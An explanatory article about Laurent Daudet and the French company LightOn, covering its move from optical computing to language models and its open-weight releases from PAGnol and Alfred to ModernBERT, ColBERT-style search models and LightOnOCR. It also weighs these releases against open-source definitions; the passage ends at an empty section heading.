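# Laurent Daudet and LightOn on open-weight AI models

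## Who Laurent Daudet is, what LightOn does and what "open" means

Laurent Daudet is a professor of physics at Université Paris Cité and one of the four founders of LightOn, a Paris company that sells software for running artificial intelligence on an organisation's own data. LightOn started in 2016 making optical computing hardware, moved into language models after 2020 and went public in November 2024. It has also released some of its models for free download on Hugging Face, the website where most AI developers publish their models. Daudet helped run the company until 1 September 2025, when he returned to academic work, and he still sits on its board.

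### From scattered light to language models

Daudet studied at the École Normale Supérieure and took a doctorate in applied mathematics in Marseille, according to LightOn's *Livrer une GenAI inégalée aux entreprises*. His speciality is signal processing. His co-founders are Igor Carron, an engineer with a background in nuclear and aerospace projects, and Sylvain Gigan and Florent Krzakala, both physics professors. LightOn came out of laboratories at PSL University, a group of Paris institutions that counts the company as one of its spin-offs.

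The founding idea came from an experiment in Gigan's laboratory, which Daudet described at a workshop in December 2025 (*Photonic computing for large-scale AI applications*). A device writes a list of numbers, x, into a laser beam. The beam passes through a material that scatters it, and a camera records the speckled pattern on the other side. That pattern is y = |Mx|², where M is a huge matrix of random numbers fixed by the material. With a million pixels at each end, M has a trillion entries, and the light multiplies by all of them at once. Nobody can choose M, so the device suits only algorithms that need a random matrix, for instance to compress data while roughly keeping the distances between points. LightOn built this into a 30-watt co-processor and rented it to researchers through the cloud.

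OpenAI introduced its language model GPT-3 in May 2020. By Daudet's figures, training it took three million hours of graphics-processor (GPU) time and cost 5 to 10 million dollars. LightOn put one of its optical processors into a supercomputer to test whether optics could speed up such training. In the process, the team learned to train language models on ordinary GPUs, and "we realized there was an immediate market for it". Daudet dates the pivot to 2021, when software became the product and optics became internal research. In a 2024 experiment that he reported in the same talk, a model with a billion parameters learned with optical help, but its performance was modest and it trained ten times more slowly than on a GPU.

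In May 2021 LightOn (2021) still called itself a "maker of photonic co-processors" and promised that its future language models would use them. By April 2022 it called itself a developer of large language models. Paradigm, its paid enterprise platform, followed in 2023. PSL University reported that LightOn listed on Euronext Growth, a Paris market for smaller companies, on 26 November 2024 and raised €13 million. LightOn remains small. Daudet's slides list a team of about 45, and BFM Bourse's *LightOn accélère sa croissance mais creuse sa perte nette* reports revenue of €1.1 million for the first half of 2026, with a wider net loss.

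### Who ran the company, and when

Daudet's title at LightOn changed over the years. Université Paris Cité's profile, *Laurent Daudet*, from the period of LightOn's first language model, lists him as chief technology officer, on leave from his chair. The OECD's later profile, also titled *Laurent Daudet*, lists him as "Co-CEO" and credits him with driving the business and technical roadmaps. In July 2025, however, LightOn's investor site named Carron as chairman and CEO and Daudet as deputy CEO, which is probably closer to the formal position. Under either title, he was one of the company's two top executives.

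That ended on 1 September 2025. LightOn (2025) announced that Daudet would give up his operational roles, keep his board seat and a significant shareholding, and chair a new Strategic Council of outside experts on the company's long-term direction. He said he was "stepping away from operations to return to the academic world". Carron then ran LightOn alone for ten months. On 9 July 2026 he resigned as chairman, chief executive and director, and the board separated the roles of chair and chief executive (LightOn, 2026). Jean-Philippe Baert, who has spent more than thirty years in business software, became chief executive. Marie de Lauzon, an independent director since the listing, became chair and made stronger "commercial execution" the priority.

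As of October 2026, Daudet is still a director. LightOn's governance page, *Investors*, also lists him on the audit committee and the committee for nominations and pay. The page has no entry for the Strategic Council, so it is unclear whether the council still meets under him.

Daudet shares responsibility for the models LightOn published before September 2025 as one of the company's managers. For later models, he has only a director's share of responsibility. The papers on PAGnol, RITA and the architecture of BLOOM, the three early projects described below, do not list him as an author, even though he helped manage the company.

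### What a model release can contain

A trained language model is stored as a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training has adjusted until the model predicts text well. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* describes a consensus that the key elements of an AI system are these parameters, the code and the training data. A licence determines what other people may do with the elements the developer releases.

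The developer can also release nothing and sell access through an API, which lets customers send text to the model and receive text back. Outsiders then depend on the seller even for basic facts about the model. Le Scao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?*, compared their own models with two that OpenAI served this way. They had to estimate the size of OpenAI's models from test scores, and they could not confirm that these were the models OpenAI had described in print. Their own model scored 1.6 points lower than the OpenAI model they estimated to be the same size. They suspected that the training data explained the gap but could not check, because OpenAI had not published the data.

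With the weights and a short program to run them, an outsider can use the model on their own machine without sending documents elsewhere. They can also fine-tune it (train it further for a narrower purpose) and keep using it after the developer abandons it. For a bank or a ministry, these abilities are most of the practical value of having the weights.

But weights reveal little about why a model behaves as it does. The training data and code can help explain it. *PAGnol* (Launay, Tommasone and colleagues, 2021) describes how LightOn first trained its French model on OSCAR, a lightly filtered collection of web pages. Given the prompt "Bonjour je suis" ("Hello I am"), the model often produced pornography. LightOn then switched to CCNet, a web collection further filtered for text resembling Wikipedia's. Someone with only the first version's weights would have seen the pornography but had to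 guess at its cause. With the data and training code, that person could have traced the cause, removed the offending pages and, given enough computing power, trained the model again.

The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences allow commercial use, modification and redistribution with few conditions. Others forbid commercial use or particular uses, so a company cannot always lawfully build on a file that anyone can download.

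### Two meanings of "open source"

"Open source" has had a settled meaning for ordinary software since the late 1990s. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), an American non-profit, maintains that definition, and in October 2024 it published one for AI. Everyone must be free to use an open-source AI system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. To make this possible, the developer has to supply the parameters, the complete code for processing the data and training the model, and "data information", which must be detailed enough for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system" (quoted in InfoQ, 2024).

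Training data was the hard part to define, and OSI's documents differ slightly on it. The definition requires information about the data. The explanatory answers in Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* go further and list "all legally shareable data used in the training process". Both allow for models whose data nobody is allowed to publish. Slides on the definition by OSPO Alliance (2025) give the example of medical AI, where training data can include patient records.

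The same slides list well-known models that fail: Meta's Llama, IBM's Granite and Mixtral, from the French company Mistral. Mixtral fails even though it carries the Apache 2.0 licence, because OSI requires more than a permissive licence on the weights. OSI says that even the phrase "open source weights" requires the data information and the code behind them.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets a different test for openness. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose AI models to write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training. A provider is exempt from the documentation duties if it releases the model under a licence that allows access, use, modification and distribution, and publishes the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use. It must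 still adopt the copyright policy and publish the training summary. The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 2 separately exempts free and open-source AI systems from the Act, except where they are high-risk or fall under its prohibitions or transparency rules.

So a company can publish its weights under Apache 2.0, keep its training code and dataset private, and qualify as "free and open-source" under the EU AI Act while failing OSI's test. Under Recital 103 of the Act, the exemptions don't cover components that a provider monetises, including through paid support or a software platform, but posting a model in an open repository doesn't in itself count as monetisation. How this applies to a firm like LightOn, which gives models away and sells a platform around them, plausibly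 depends on whether the free copy is complete and usable on its own.

The term "open weights" avoids the dispute. It means only that people can download the trained parameters and run them, which anyone can verify in a few minutes. Questions about data, code and licence can then be answered separately. "Open weights" is the safer description for most of what companies, including LightOn, call open source.

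### The releases before 2023

LightOn announced its first language model, PAGnol, on 4 May 2021. It built the model with a team at Inria, the French national institute for computer science, and trained it on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer with conventional GPUs. PAGnol came in four sizes, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and the largest was then the biggest model for French. Launay and colleagues write in their paper's abstract that only the three smaller sizes are public, but in its conclusion that the largest can be downloaded too, so it is unclear whether the largest was available before March 2024. That month, a doctoral student at Inria uploaded it to Hugging Face as LightOn's *pagnol-xl*, and all four sizes are there under the MIT licence.

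PAGnol comes fairly close to OSI's standard. The paper names the dataset and describes the training in detail. But the public code, LightOn's *LairGPT*, runs the models and does not train them, so "open weights" is the accurate label. The AI Act's duties would hardly apply to a model this small. Training the largest version took about 2.6 × 10²⁰ operations, nearly four hundred times less than the 10²³ that the European Commission uses as a rough minimum for "general-purpose" models. LightOn now offers PAGnol "for reproducibility purposes" on the model's page, *PAGnol*, and does not claim there that it is competitive.

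RITA, from May 2022, applies the same technique to proteins. It predicts the next amino acid in a chain, as a language model predicts the next word in a text. LightOn's researchers made it with colleagues at Oxford and Harvard Medical School, in four sizes up to 1.2 billion parameters, and trained it on over 280 million sequences from a public database. In *RITA*, Hesslow, Zanichelli and colleagues (2022) explain that they put the weights on Hugging Face because the largest comparable model, ProGen, was closed, and because outsiders with access to a model find abilities that its makers missed. They give the example of AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind had trained to predict the shapes of single protein chains. Independent researchers discovered that it could also predict how several chains fit together.

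LightOn contributed to BLOOM but never owned it. BigScience, a large research collaboration, published the 176-billion-parameter model in July 2022. Daniel Hesslow of LightOn was an equal first author on the study by Le Scao and colleagues that settled BLOOM's design, and Julien Launay, also of LightOn, was one of the study's two supervisors. The group trained many small models, most with 1.3 billion parameters, and changed one design choice at a time to see which choices to use in the large model. Anyone can download BLOOM, but its model card, which *Stronger Together* (2023) reproduces, specifies a RAIL licence. RAIL licences prohibit a list of harmful uses, which conflicts with OSI's freedom to use a system for any purpose.

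LightOn released the models it meant to sell on different terms. In April 2022 it launched Muse, a subscription API to the VLM-4 family of models, which covered French, English, German, Spanish and Italian (LightOn, 2022). Lyra-fr, a French model with 10 billion parameters, more than six times the size of the largest PAGnol, reached Amazon's cloud at the end of December (LightOn, 2022). Poli and Tan explained in *LightOn Lyra-fr model is now available on Amazon SageMaker* that customers had to request access before they could try it. AWS Marketplace's *LightOn Lyra-Fr 10B* lists a price of five dollars per machine per hour, on top of Amazon's own charges, and the model comes under LightOn's own licence agreement. Customers rented Lyra-fr but could run it inside their own Amazon accounts, which gave them some control over their data.

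In September 2025, LightOn's Hugging Face page listed 25 downloadable models, including the four PAGnol and four RITA models but not Lyra-fr or VLM-4. LightOn also leaves Lyra-fr out of its own catalogue of open-source work. Yet in his December 2025 talk, Daudet put Lyra beside PAGnol and RITA under the heading "Contributions to open-source LLMs". On the available record, that is either a mistake or a very loose use of "open-source", because Lyra-fr was a commercial service and there is no sign that LightOn ever published its weights.

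## Alfred, the open model whose better version was kept for customers

On 31 July 2023 LightOn published its next large model, Alfred-40B-0723, again as a free download, under the Apache 2.0 licence. This time the company had not trained the model from scratch. It built Alfred, a chat model with 40 billion parameters, from Falcon-40B, a base model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. LightOn presented Alfred in *Introducing Alfred-40B-0723* (2023) as an assistant that could summarise and classify a business's documents and answer questions about them. It added that customers of Paradigm, its paid platform, had a more advanced version.

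Alfred is long out of date, but it matters here as an early attempt to give a model away and sell a product around it.

### From Falcon to Alfred

A base model such as Falcon has learned only to continue text, so it may follow a question with more questions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains it to write answers that people prefer. LightOn's *Model Card for Alfred-40B-0723* (2023) lists the company's RLHF settings, which fit the usual method.

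Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, and people mark the better one. A separate reward model learns from these choices to give any answer a score, r. The language model then generates a batch of new answers, 1,024 in Alfred's case, and the reward model scores them.

If the developers simply maximised r, the language model would learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, for instance by repeating phrases that happen to score well. They therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

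R = r − β log(p / p₀)

Here p is the probability the model now gives to an answer, and p₀ is the probability the starting model gave to it. LightOn set β to 0.01. If training has made an answer a thousand times more likely, the logarithm is about 6.9 and the answer loses about 0.07 points. Whether that penalty is light depends on the typical size of r, which the card doesn't give.

The training program then adjusts the language model to make answers with a high R more likely. It judges whether a score is high by comparing it with a value model's advance prediction. LightOn used PPO, a common algorithm that keeps each adjustment small. Once a word's probability has moved about 20% in the rewarded direction, PPO gives no extra credit for moving it further in that round. The model then writes new answers and the cycle repeats, for at most 200 steps in Alfred's case.

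For this, LightOn rented 128 Nvidia A100 GPUs through SageMaker, Amazon's cloud service for machine learning, and arranged them in an 8 × 4 × 4 grid. Each group of eight GPUs held a quarter of the model's layers and split the arithmetic within each layer. Four groups, or 32 GPUs, held one copy of the model, and four copies ran in parallel on different data.

The training data came from four public datasets (OpenAssistant's oasst1, Anthropic's hh-rlhf, Databricks' dolly and Natural Instructions v2) and an internal one called "momentum-internal". LightOn described the internal set as prompts that its staff had rated as top quality in their daily work.

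On standard benchmarks, Alfred was clearly worse than Falcon at arithmetic and also worse at answering questions, but it was better at natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another). Common sense, reasoning and reading comprehension hardly changed. LightOn's explanation was that these tests pick the answer the model gives the highest probability, and RLHF makes those probabilities less reliable. That is plausible, but human evaluation would need to support it, and LightOn's was still under way when it wrote the card.

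### What an outsider could do with it

Anyone with suitable machines could run Alfred, repeat the benchmark tests and fine-tune it further. They could also fine-tune Falcon-40B on the four public datasets with LightOn's settings, and would probably get a similar kind of model.

Outsiders could not reproduce Alfred exactly. LightOn kept its internal prompts private and, it appears, its custom RLHF code too. The model card doesn't link to the reward model, which determined what counted as a good answer, or give the proportions in which LightOn mixed the datasets. LightOn also warned that it had not thoroughly explored several settings, including the learning rate and the number of sampled answers, and that nobody should treat them as a standard. LightOn called Alfred open-source, but "open weights" is more accurate because, without the training code, the model doesn't meet the Open Source Initiative's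 definition.

Running the model was expensive too. LightOn's sample code uses two bytes per parameter, so the model's 40 billion parameters take up 80 gigabytes. They would fill two of the 40-gigabyte A100s that LightOn used, leaving no room for the conversation being processed. In practice a user needed at least three of those cards, or two of the 80-gigabyte version, which a large company could afford but few individuals could.

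According to the model card, Alfred tended to answer short English greetings such as "Hello" in Spanish, and sometimes put its whole reply in quotation marks or added a stage direction such as "[sadly]". LightOn attributed these faults to patterns in the public datasets. It also warned that Alfred would repeat stereotypes from the web and worked mainly in English, French, German and Spanish. It advised users to add their own safeguards and listed production use "without adequate assessment of risks and mitigation" as out of scope.

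This last limit was advice, not a condition of the Apache 2.0 licence. Still, the card was more cautious than the launch announcement, which promised businesses a "reliable partner" and a "ready-to-go solution". A company that downloaded Alfred would have had to do the risk assessment itself or pay someone else to.

### The version for customers

LightOn announced a successor on 17 November 2023. According to LightOn's *Introducing Alfred-40B-1023* (2023), the new model invented fewer facts, could reply "I don't know" and was better at answering from a user's documents. It could take in about 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at once. LightOn still built the model on Falcon and trained it on SageMaker. The company again called the model open-source and again promised that Paradigm users would "always have access to the most advanced version".

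Neither announcement compares the public model with the customers' version. Outsiders had no way to tell whether that version was much better or had only received a few weeks of extra tuning.

LightOn's *Document d'enregistrement* (2024), the registration document that the French markets regulator approved before the company's stock-market listing, lists a third Falcon-based version, Alfred-40B-1123. It credits this version with the same improvements that LightOn had announced for 1023. That passage calls the first two versions an open model but doesn't repeat the label for 1123. So 1123 may have been the Paradigm edition, though LightOn does not confirm this.

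In the same document, LightOn argues that customers can trust open models because outsiders can audit them. That argument is weaker if customers use a different version from the one outsiders can download. Outsiders could learn something about the Paradigm version by testing the public Alfred, but not what the later training had changed.

By the summer of 2024 LightOn had dropped Falcon. Alfred-V3 used Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and became the default model in Paradigm. At two bytes per parameter, it needs 16 gigabytes of memory, which fits on a single A100. LightOn cited the cheaper hardware as a reason for the change, since it wanted many more customers to install the platform.

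### Why give a model away

At the time of the filing, LightOn had two products. Forge was a toolkit, sold with expert help, for organisations that wanted to build or fine-tune their own models. LightOn expected Forge contracts to be worth from several hundred thousand to several million euros. Paradigm combined a language model with document search, a chat interface, usage dashboards and automated agents. LightOn expected Paradigm contracts to be worth from tens to hundreds of thousands of euros, and customers would also pay for the computing.

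Forge brought in most of LightOn's early revenue. Total revenue reached €8.0 million in 2023, four times that of 2022, but 95% came from one customer whose contract had ended by the time of the filing. One Forge project helped a research institute in Europe, the Middle East or Africa build a model with more than 100 billion parameters. The filing does not name the institute, but the description fits the Technology Innovation Institute, which made Falcon. If it was the client, LightOn had a closer link to Falcon's makers than most companies that downloaded Falcon.

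LightOn wanted to replace such one-off contracts with Paradigm licences that bring in money every year. An open model helps to sell these licences because the customer depends less on one supplier and can decline an update or go back to an earlier version, whereas some closed providers impose their updates. Free releases probably also bring publicity. According to the filing, the great majority of sales so far had come from customers who approached LightOn themselves, and the company counted press coverage and scientific articles among the ways they might hear of it.

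In the filing, LightOn also lists the open-source community among its competitors and warns that rivals could build on technology it had opened. It notes that intellectual property law gives AI models little specific protection, so companies mostly rely on secrecy. It cites five employees who had recently left to found their own company as an example of how it could lose know-how and source code. Keeping back the newest version and the training code would make sense given these risks, although LightOn does not give them as its reasons.

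LightOn also depended on other companies keeping their models open. If Meta tightened Llama's licence or began to charge for commercial use, LightOn might have to raise its prices. If some countries restricted the use of open models, LightOn might have to build its own base model sooner than planned, at considerable cost.

Daudet was co-CEO throughout this period, but the reasoning is the company's. He is not among the six people credited on the Alfred model card, and Carron alone signed for the registration document. When LightOn (2024) announced the filing, Daudet and Carron made a joint statement about growth, partnerships and keeping the company independent, but they did not mention open models.

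So far Paradigm has not replaced the lost Forge income. Revenue fell to €1.1 million in 2024 and recovered to €1.7 million in 2025, according to the company results in L'Avenir. Sales of Paradigm licences nearly tripled in 2025, but the net loss grew from €4.8 million to €7.4 million. In the registration document, LightOn had aimed for about €6 million in annual recurring revenue by the end of 2025. It reached €1.9 million and blamed late GPU deliveries to customers and slow purchasing decisions.

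Quartr's *LightOn (ALTAI) Q2 2026 TU earnings summary* (2026) gives the same €1.9 million for June 2026, even though licence sales in the first half of the year were 34% higher than a year earlier. The target of about €40 million in revenue for 2027 now looks out of reach.

### What LightOn sells now

Since the listing, LightOn has moved towards tools for reading and searching documents. In June 2026 it launched LightOn Console, which developers can use without installing Paradigm. LightOn (2026) describes three services that a customer's software can call. One turns files such as scanned forms and tables into structured text, one extracts particular facts, and one searches by meaning. LightOnOCR-2 reads the documents, and two models called LateOn and DenseOn search them. Customers pay by usage, and the business version also requires a paid licence.

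None of these is a chat model like Alfred. Console finds the relevant passages, and the customer chooses the language model that does the writing. By 2024, Paradigm customers could already replace Alfred with another open model or a proprietary one. Neither the 2025 results nor the Console announcement mentions Alfred, so it is unclear whether Paradigm still uses it.

The relation between the free and paid models has also changed. With Alfred, LightOn told users of the free model that paying customers had a better one. LightOnOCR-2, by contrast, is available under Apache 2.0 and is also central to Console, as LightOn (2026) pointed out in June.

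The newest product is LightOn Suite, a platform for building AI applications on a company's own data. LightOn launched it on 13 October on the cloud of Scaleway, a French provider (LightOn, 2026). It probably relies on the same family of document and search models. LightOnOCR-3 is an obvious candidate because it was released five days earlier (Euronext, 2026), but this is a guess.

### How sovereign is it?

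LightOn described Forge and Paradigm as "sovereign" when it prepared to go public. The label fits badly with where the technology came from. The first Alfred started from an Emirati model, and LightOn tuned it on American chips in an American company's cloud. Alfred-V3, the default when LightOn made the claim, started from an American model. The company names Google and Amazon as its main cloud suppliers in the registration document, and concedes that it could struggle to train models if Nvidia and AMD stopped selling GPUs in Europe.

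LightOn responds that sovereignty depends mainly on where the model runs and who controls the data. A customer can install Paradigm on its own servers, including ones with no internet connection. The customer's documents and questions then stay on those machines, and LightOn sees them only if invited. Daudet has made a similar case for on-premises AI. This addresses the worry about confidential data well. Once a bank has the weights on its own disks, neither Abu Dhabi nor Amazon can read its files or switch the model off.

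But the answer holds only for customers who choose that kind of installation. LightOn also offered Paradigm as a hosted service and let customers run it on private clouds from large international providers. The filing warns that American authorities can demand data under the CLOUD Act, a US law of 2018. Suite's launch on Scaleway, a French host, reduces that exposure. In March 2026, LightOn (2026) added web search from a company called Linkup to Paradigm and described the result as a fully controlled European technology stack. Customers of a hosted service must still trust both LightOn and the host.

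A customer that runs a model locally still depends on whoever makes the next one. With Alfred on its own servers, it could keep using the model indefinitely but could not make a new Falcon or Llama, and neither could LightOn without much more money. Customers also rely on LightOn to maintain Paradigm. This is a concern because, by Quartr's account of the company's mid-2026 guidance, its cash would last only until the end of the year. In September LightOn renewed its bond financing, for up to €4 million, to give itself more time.

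## ModernBERT and the search and document models that followed

LightOn made Alfred by tuning another developer's model, but it helped train its next large release, ModernBERT, from scratch. LightOn and the American research lab Answer.AI released ModernBERT on 19 December 2024. The model turns text into numbers for search and classification, and cannot hold a conversation. Most of LightOn's notable models since then are either based on ModernBERT or do the related job of extracting text from scanned pages.

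### What an encoder does

A chat model writes one token at a time and can use only the tokens before it. An encoder processes a whole passage at once, so its representation of a word can depend on the words on both sides. It outputs a list of numbers, called a vector or embedding. Developers fine-tune the encoder until a question and a passage that answers it get similar vectors. A search system can then compute the vectors for a company's documents in advance. When a question arrives, the system computes its vector and looks for the nearest document vectors.

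The standard encoder was BERT, which Google released in 2018. In *Finally, a Replacement for BERT*, Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024) put its downloads at more than 68 million a month. Encoders remain in use because they are cheap to run. The same announcement gives the example of FineWeb-Edu, a project that sorted 15 trillion tokens of web text by quality. A fine-tuned BERT-type model did most of the sorting for about $60,000. Using Google's Gemini Flash, the cheapest of the popular chat models, would have cost more than $1 million.

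LightOn had an obvious use for a better encoder, since the language model in Paradigm can do little with the wrong passages.

### Longer documents at lower cost

ModernBERT accepts 8,192 tokens, enough for a long contract or report, while BERT accepts 512, or roughly 400 words. Long inputs require much more computation for attention, the step in which a model determines how the tokens relate to each other. With global attention, the model compares every token with every other one, which takes about 67 million comparisons (8,192 × 8,192) per layer at full length.

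ModernBERT does this only in every third layer. The other layers use local attention, which compares each token only with those in a window of 128 around it and takes about a million comparisons per layer. Averaged over all layers, ModernBERT makes about a third as many comparisons as a fully global design. The local layers are enough for most phrasing and grammar, and the global ones connect distant parts of the document.

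The developers also removed padding, the filler tokens that encoders usually add to make the texts in a batch equally long. On a consumer graphics card, the smaller ModernBERT processed 134,000 tokens per second from long documents of mixed length, twice as many as the next fastest encoder.

In *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024) describe two sizes of ModernBERT, with 149 million and 395 million parameters. They trained both on 2 trillion tokens of mostly English web pages, code and scientific writing. They hid 30% of the tokens in each text, compared with 15% for BERT, and trained the models to predict them from the surrounding text. Texts were at most 1,024 tokens long for the first 1.7 trillion tokens of training, and only the last 300 billion used the full length.

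On BEIR, a collection of search tasks scored by how high the relevant documents rank, the smaller ModernBERT got 41.6 points, against 41.4 for GTE-en-MLM, a recent rival, and 38.9 for BERT. ModernBERT had a much larger lead in searching programming questions, probably because it was the only encoder in the comparison with code in its training data. On GLUE, a set of sentence-understanding tests, the smaller model narrowly beat the previous leader, DeBERTaV3, but the larger one finished a point behind it.

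Which model scored higher on long documents depended on the search method. With a single vector per document and no extra training on long texts, the smaller ModernBERT scored 27.4 and GTE-en-MLM 34.3. With a separate vector for each token, ModernBERT scored 80.2 and GTE-en-MLM 69.3. LightOn built its next search models on the second method.

Warner and colleagues had studied only English, and they warned that their work on ModernBERT was "not directly applicable to other languages". But LightOn (2024) presented the model in its press release as designed for French and European workplaces. A French customer would have needed a version with further training.

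### The missing training data

ModernBERT's weights are on Answer.AI's Hugging Face account under the Apache 2.0 licence, which is why LightOn's own list of models leaves them out. LightOn paid for the computing, which ran on Cloud Avenue, a service of the French telecoms company Orange, whereas Alfred's training had run on Amazon's cloud. Daudet is not among the paper's fourteen authors, but four of them worked at LightOn, including Antoine Chaffin, one of the three people who led the project.

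Besides the finished weights, the partners published FlexBERT, the code framework in which they had built the model, and promised all the intermediate checkpoints (copies saved during training) from before the final phase. The developers made the model's adjustments smaller only in that phase, which covered the last 50 billion tokens. This means someone with medical or legal text can take an earlier checkpoint, train it on that text and do the final phase themselves.

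Warner and colleagues did not release the training data. They name the kinds of source and report that they chose the mixture by experiment, but an outsider can't assemble the same 2 trillion tokens from that. They suspected that ModernBERT's lead on long documents came from its long training, perhaps helped by local attention, and left the question for later work. With the data, other researchers could test this by training versions with and without local attention. ModernBERT is therefore an open-weight model with unusually good documentation, but it probably falls short of the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI.

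NeoBERT, which Lola Le Breton and colleagues published in early 2025, shows that a competitive encoder can be trained on public data. It has 250 million parameters and accepts 4,096 tokens, half as many as ModernBERT. Its developers trained it on RefinedWeb, a public web collection from the Abu Dhabi institute that made Falcon, and released the training scripts along with the weights. They reported that NeoBERT beat ModernBERT on MTEB, a broad test of embeddings, after they had fine-tuned both in the same way. They ran that comparison themselves, as ModernBERT's developers did theirs, but anyone who doubts the result can retrain NeoBERT.

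LightOn's researchers later began publishing training data too. In July 2025 Chaffin and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University introduced Ettin, a set of encoders and matching text-generating models, and released the training data. The encoders use a recipe close to ModernBERT's, so researchers can inspect the data behind a similar model, although the release doesn't reveal what ModernBERT itself was trained on.

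### What other people built

BioClinical ModernBERT, from June 2025, is the kind of adaptation the checkpoints were meant for. Researchers led by Thomas Sounack of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston, working with Chaffin, continued ModernBERT's training on more than 50 billion tokens of biomedical papers and clinical notes. This cost far less than training an encoder from scratch would have. They reported better results than earlier medical encoders on four tasks. Patient records are often too long for BERT and too sensitive to send to an outside provider, so a small model with a long context that runs on a hospital's own machines suits them.

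Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, also fine-tuned the smaller version of ModernBERT for search. LightOn then built its own model, GTE-ModernColBERT, on Alibaba's version ("GTE" is Alibaba's name for its embedding models). The permissive licence thus let LightOn benefit from Alibaba's improvements to a model LightOn had paid to train.

### One vector per token

GTE-ModernColBERT uses late interaction, a method from ColBERT, a search model that Stanford researchers introduced in 2020. An ordinary search encoder squeezes a whole document into one vector, and details get lost, especially in long texts. A late-interaction model keeps one vector for every token. It compares each query token with all the document's tokens, keeps only the best match, and adds up these best matches:

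score = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · dⱼ)

Here qᵢ is the vector of the i-th query token, dⱼ is the vector of the j-th document token, and the product measures how similar they are. Suppose someone searches for "unpaid invoice" and one document contains "overdue bill March". With invented similarities, the calculation goes like this:

| Query token | "overdue" | "bill" | "March" | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
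| "unpaid" | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| "invoice" | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The document scores 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7. A second document, "blank invoice template", scores 1.0 for "invoice", but its best match for "unpaid" scores only 0.3. Its total is 1.3, so it ranks lower even though it contains the exact word "invoice".

The interaction is "late" because the model encodes the query and the document separately and compares them only at the end, so a company can still process its documents in advance. Late interaction takes more storage because a passage of 300 tokens needs 300 vectors instead of one, although developers can make each vector smaller.

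### Two search models with different licences

LightOn released GTE-ModernColBERT under Apache 2.0 at the end of April 2025 and publicised it in May. It averaged just under 55 points on BEIR, about a point more than the previous best small model of its type. On LongEmbed, a test with much longer documents, it scored 88, about nine points above the next-best model, although LightOn had trained it on passages of only 300 tokens. This is consistent with the ModernBERT paper, in which late-interaction models handled long texts without special training.

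Reason-ModernColBERT followed in May. LightOn trained it for questions that share few words with their answers, such as a programming problem that calls for a particular theorem. On BRIGHT, a benchmark of such questions, it beat models many times its size. On the Stack Exchange part of the benchmark, it scored more than 2.5 points higher than ReasonIR-8B, a model about fifty times larger that was trained on the same data.

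But companies can't use Reason-ModernColBERT in a product, because its CC BY-NC 4.0 licence allows sharing and modification with credit but forbids commercial use. LightOn explained that the restriction came from the ReasonIR training data, which was released on the same terms. ReasonIR also came with the code for generating that data, so a company could produce its own set and retrain the model in a couple of hours. Even so, the ban on commercial use means the model is not open source by the Open Source Initiative's definition.

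A stored copy of LightOn's Hugging Face page from 18 September 2025 shows that GTE-ModernColBERT had 14,600 downloads in the preceding month and Reason-ModernColBERT had nearly 3,000. The second public version of Alfred had about 1,600, and the first had seven. Automated systems often download the same file repeatedly, so these figures don't count users. But they suggest that outsiders found more use for LightOn's small search tools than for Alfred, its 40-billion-parameter chat model.

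### Reading scanned pages

LightOn published ModernBERT and the two ColBERT-type models while Daudet was still helping to run the company. All three generations of LightOnOCR came after he had left operations.

A search system can only search text it can read, and companies keep much of their text in scans, forms and tables. Optical character recognition (OCR) usually relies on a chain of programs that find the blocks of text, recognise the characters and work out the reading order, so an early mistake spoils the later steps. LightOnOCR replaces the chain with one network. A vision encoder turns a page image into vectors, and a decoder, which works like a small chat model, writes out the text in order. Because it is one network, developers can fine-tune all of it on examples such as their own invoices.

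LightOn released the first version, LightOnOCR-1B, in October 2025 under Apache 2.0. The company built the billion-parameter model partly from existing ones. FriendliAI's *Model Overview*, a hosting company's copy of LightOn's model card, describes a vision encoder based on Pixtral, from France's Mistral, and a decoder based on Qwen3, from China's Alibaba. France's public investment bank, Bpifrance, helped fund the work through a project called Scribe. French public money therefore supported a model that relies on a Chinese component to generate its output. Daudet has addressed the policy question of whether Europe should depend on such components.

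LightOn reported that the model ran 1.7 times as fast as DeepSeek's OCR model and 6.5 times as fast as another competitor, dots.ocr. The company also promised to publish the training pages.

LightOnOCR-2 followed in January 2026, again with a billion parameters and under Apache 2.0. It led the OlmOCR benchmark of difficult PDF pages with about 83 points out of 100, ahead of models up to nine times its size. It can also locate the pictures on a page by giving the corners of a box around each one. LightOn trained this skill with reinforcement learning, but without the human preferences that Alfred had needed. A program compared the model's box with the correct one and gave a higher reward the more they overlapped.

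Training the model to predict bounding boxes made it slightly worse at reading text, so LightOn published one version for text, one for boxes, and a compromise made by merging weights. It also released two base versions for people who wanted to fine-tune the model or repeat the last stages of its training.

This time LightOn also released the training data. It gives the size of the open datasets as 16 million pages on Hugging Face but 23 million on its own website, and it is unclear why the figures differ. Either way, this is much more than the company released with Alfred. An outsider can see which pages the model learned from and could train a similar one. But nobody outside Mistral and Alibaba could rebuild it from scratch, because those companies have not published the data behind Pixtral and Qwen3.

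LightOnOCR-3 came out on 8 October 2026. According to ABC Bourse's *LightOn lance LightOn Suite et rend LightOnOCR-3 disponible en API managée* (2026), it comes in two sizes, with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters, and can describe images as well as transcribe text. LightOn says the model ranks first by average score on three open benchmarks. LightOn Suite uses it to read documents, and developers can rent it separately through Scaleway.

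LightOn calls LightOnOCR-3 open source, but its licence is unconfirmed. Judging by the earlier versions, it is probably Apache 2.0. It is also unclear whether LightOn published any new training data with the model.

### The reasons LightOn gave

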